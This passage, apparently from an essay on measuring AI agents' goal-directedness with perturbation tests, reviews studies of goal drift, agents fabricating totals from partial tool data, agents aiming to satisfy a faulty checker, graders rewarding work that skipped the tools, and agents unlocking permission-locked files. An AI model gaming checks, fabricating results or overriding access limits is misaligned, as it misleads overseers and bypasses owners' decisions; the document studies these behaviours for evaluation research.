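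Everitt and colleagues test what a model can do by giving it each part of the task separately, in this case measuring the height of a single block. Each measurement is typically off by a tenth of the height, or 1 centimetre for a 10-centimetre block, and averaging four measurements halves the error. Every model took more measurements when measuring was the whole task than when it was a step towards building something. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and went ahead without doing so.

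Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their abilities fully, but no model clearly did so on the tasks that involved measuring. All eight models are now old, so their scores can't be assumed to apply to current ones. The method is still useful because it separates failures due to lacking an ability from failures to use it fully, which a simple success rate combines.

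Two of the tests involve disturbances. In one, random actions replace a fifth of the model's own, and passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupt the task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash still scored very high, though not perfectly. In the other, the model has to build a tower of 15 blocks, which collapses at a certain height, and Everitt and colleagues record whether the model starts again. Apart from the Gemini models, the models that rebuilt more also scored higher on the main tasks, which is some evidence that models that persist after a setback also tend to use their abilities more fully.

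Unlike the evidence from the falling tower, the score relies on the assumption that a model makes a full effort on the small tasks. A model that is equally careless with one block and with five can therefore get a perfect score.

### Keeping to a goal over many steps

The disturbances described so far interrupt a single task. Over a long run, an agent can also lose its target gradually. Arike and colleagues (2025) call this goal drift in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*. They put agents in charge of a simulated share portfolio with an instruction such as "maximise profit", then sent them news and messages that favoured cutting emissions instead. All the agents they tested tended to drift when the task was long and required them to adapt.

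Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models. They measured drift at each step as

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{S - M}{T},$$

where *S* is the money in shares that serve the instructed goal, *M* is the money in shares that serve the rival goal, and *T* is the total budget. An agent with 80 per cent of its budget in the right shares and 20 per cent in the wrong ones has a drift of 0.2. Over 30 steps, GPT-4o-mini drifted, but GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the other newer models stayed at or near zero.

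Menon and colleagues then let GPT-4o-mini drift for 30 steps and gave its portfolio and conversation to a newer model. This is a good test of equifinality if the observer's state space includes the conversation, because the newer model starts from a state it would not have reached on its own. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to maximising profit. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift. So newer models have wider basins of attraction than GPT-4o-mini, but an earlier agent's mistakes can still push most of them out.

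Drift can be hard to distinguish from a different reading of the instructions. In another test, several models put each new budget into the right shares but kept the wrong shares they already held. GPT-5-mini struggled to recover fully with a vague prompt, but did so when the prompt said explicitly that the whole budget, including existing shares, had to serve the goal. Its target under the vague prompt may have been narrower than the researchers intended.

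In a further experiment, the models were told to maximise profit, and after 15 steps the researchers rewrote the original instruction to ask for lower emissions instead. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, so a small change to the text retargeted them. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept maximising profit. By the researchers' measure, these two models had drifted from their goal, though an observer who didn't know that the instruction had changed would have called them persistent.

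### Separating the checker from the task

The manager's agent raises the same problem. It gave the right total and the checker accepted it, so its success fits the goal of finding the true total and the goal of getting an answer past the checker equally well. More persistence would not help to decide between them, because if the agent had worked through ten refusals before it reported €7,000, it would have been persistent towards both. Knowing that a competent agent contains a model of its surroundings would not help either, since the same model could serve either goal.

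In practice, checks do not always show whether an agent has done its task. On tasks where a tool returned only part of the data, Kaynar and colleagues' full monitor reduced fabrications only from 38 to 32 per cent, and a version without its final language-model check did not reduce them. The monitor usually did not intervene because no error had appeared, and a total computed from half of the rows is correct for those rows. In Iannillo and colleagues' study, one agent did unit conversions from memory instead of using the tools. The language model that graded it gave it 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task and 1.2 for its use of tools.

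These cases show that an answer can pass a check even when the agent hasn't done the task properly, but they don't show that the agent was aiming at the check. An agent that is trying to find the true total will still report half of it if it doesn't notice that rows are missing. To tell which goal the agent has, the experimenter has to disturb the checker and leave the data unchanged.

Suppose the database returns all six payments, but somebody has altered the checker to add up only the first three. The agent submits €7,000. The checker rejects it with the message "expected the sum of rows 1 to 3", which is €3,500. The manager's request for all payments from July to September is still in the conversation.

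| Disturbance | Agent aiming at the checker | Agent aiming at the total | The same, but careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | €7,000 | €7,000 | €7,000 |
| The database leaves out three rows | €3,500 | €7,000, from the bank statements | €3,500 |
| The checker leaves out three rows | €3,500 | €7,000, and reports the faulty checker | €7,000 |

An experimenter can distinguish an agent that aims to satisfy the checker from a careless one by altering the checker, which leaves all six payments visible to the agent, but not by hiding rows in the database. The experimenter should also record what the agent had seen before it answered. As *SSCBench* (2026) explains, two runs can contain the same fault and end in the same result even though only one of the agents received information that contradicted the fault.

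An agent might still answer €3,500 innocently, because it takes the checker's message as a correction from the manager. The experimenter can test this by adding a line to the request saying that the checker sometimes makes mistakes and that the manager needs the full total. If the agent still answers €3,500, the checker is a better guide than the manager's request to what the agent will do next.

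Developers have often found trained AI systems exploiting flaws in how they are scored, so an agent that aims to satisfy the checker is a realistic possibility.

### Whether goals can be measured at all

The test assumes that "the true total" and "whatever the checker accepts" are definite goals, which an agent either has or lacks. Rajcic and Søgaard argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no measurement can objectively establish whether an agent has such a goal. They give three main reasons.

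A goal can always be described more specifically. A mouse that runs to some cheese might want cheese, this piece of cheese, or cheese now rather than tomorrow. Each added condition gives a different goal, and Rajcic and Søgaard see no general way to decide which description is right.

They also argue that a measure that compares behaviour with the best possible strategy becomes impractical when agents respond to each other. Suppose two mice compete for the cheese, and one sees the other walk away from it. The other mouse may be bluffing, or it may have a poor sense of smell. To work out its best move, each mouse has to model the other, which is modelling it in return. Methods for solving such problems exist, but the computation they require grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

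Looking inside the system may not help either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to identify each network's task from its raw weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that many different internal arrangements can serve the same goal, and that a measurement of goal-directedness describes the fit between a system and the observer's model of it.

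A defender of perturbation tests can accept much of this. The number of possible goals is unlimited, so no set of tests can establish that an agent has exactly one of them. But a test can rule out one of two named goals, and each added condition suggests such a test. To find out whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese or any piece, we can put another piece closer. If both goals would produce the same behavior under every possible disturbance, choosing between them doesn't change any prediction about the mouse.

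The problem of the two mice matters less for a perturbation test, because the experimenter doesn't need to calculate the best strategy. She can take one mouse away, or move the cheese, and see what happens. The experiment with neural networks is better evidence for testing behaviour than against it. The two groups of networks had learned different tasks, so giving them the same inputs should tell them apart easily. The experiment also provides little evidence about large language models, because researchers can examine a model's internal activity while it runs instead of relying on its raw weights.

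A perturbation test cannot guarantee that the agent will behave the same way outside the test. Rajcic and Søgaard recognise that this difficulty also applies to their own proposal, which is to observe how features such as persistence develop in agents placed in realistic simulations under different constraints. Their proposal is similar enough to perturbation testing that the disagreement is mostly about whether to call the result a measurement of goals.

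### Stopping and asking for help

Suppose all three of the manager's sources are unavailable, so the agent stops, explains what it tried and asks for access to the accounting service. If the target set contains only conversations that end with the right total, the agent has failed to reach that set.

Researchers classify such stops in different ways. Zhu and colleagues count stopping as a successful recovery if a task has no other route. Woo and colleagues consider it the correct response to an error that the agent cannot fix. Kaynar and colleagues put it in a separate category, better than fabrication but not a recovery.

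One could say that the agent has a wider goal, which is for the manager to have either the right total or a true account of why it is missing. The agent can then achieve its goal by stopping and explaining the failure. This interpretation is often reasonable, but it is too easy to invent a wider goal after the event, since one could also say that an agent that gave up at the first error had the goal of trying once.

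The wider goal therefore needs its own perturbation tests. An agent with this goal should stop only when it has run out of routes, and resume work when somebody restores one. If a message to the manager fails to send, the agent should look for another way to deliver it. An agent that has merely given up would do none of these things.

Many of the runs in Kaynar and colleagues' experiment would fail the test of persistence. After a tool refused permission, 78 per cent of runs ended in an honest failure, although every task had another route.

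Kaynar and colleagues had also prevented the agents from changing the permissions on a locked file. When they lifted this restriction, DeepSeek-V4's rate of correct recovery on the affected tasks rose from 10 to 82 per cent. This is an impressive response to a perturbation, but the file's owner may not want it. A file may be locked by accident or because somebody wants to keep the agent out, and the error message is the same in both cases.

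An agent can find out whether it is allowed to unlock a file by asking the manager first. Everitt and colleagues observe that many ethical principles require an agent not to use every available means. For example, it is good to make money, but not by fraud. An agent that asks first may be less persistent towards the total and more persistent towards what the manager wants overall. The experimenter can check this by varying the manager's reply. If the agent is able to unlock the file in either case, but does so after a yes and not after a no, its target set includes respecting the manager's decision.
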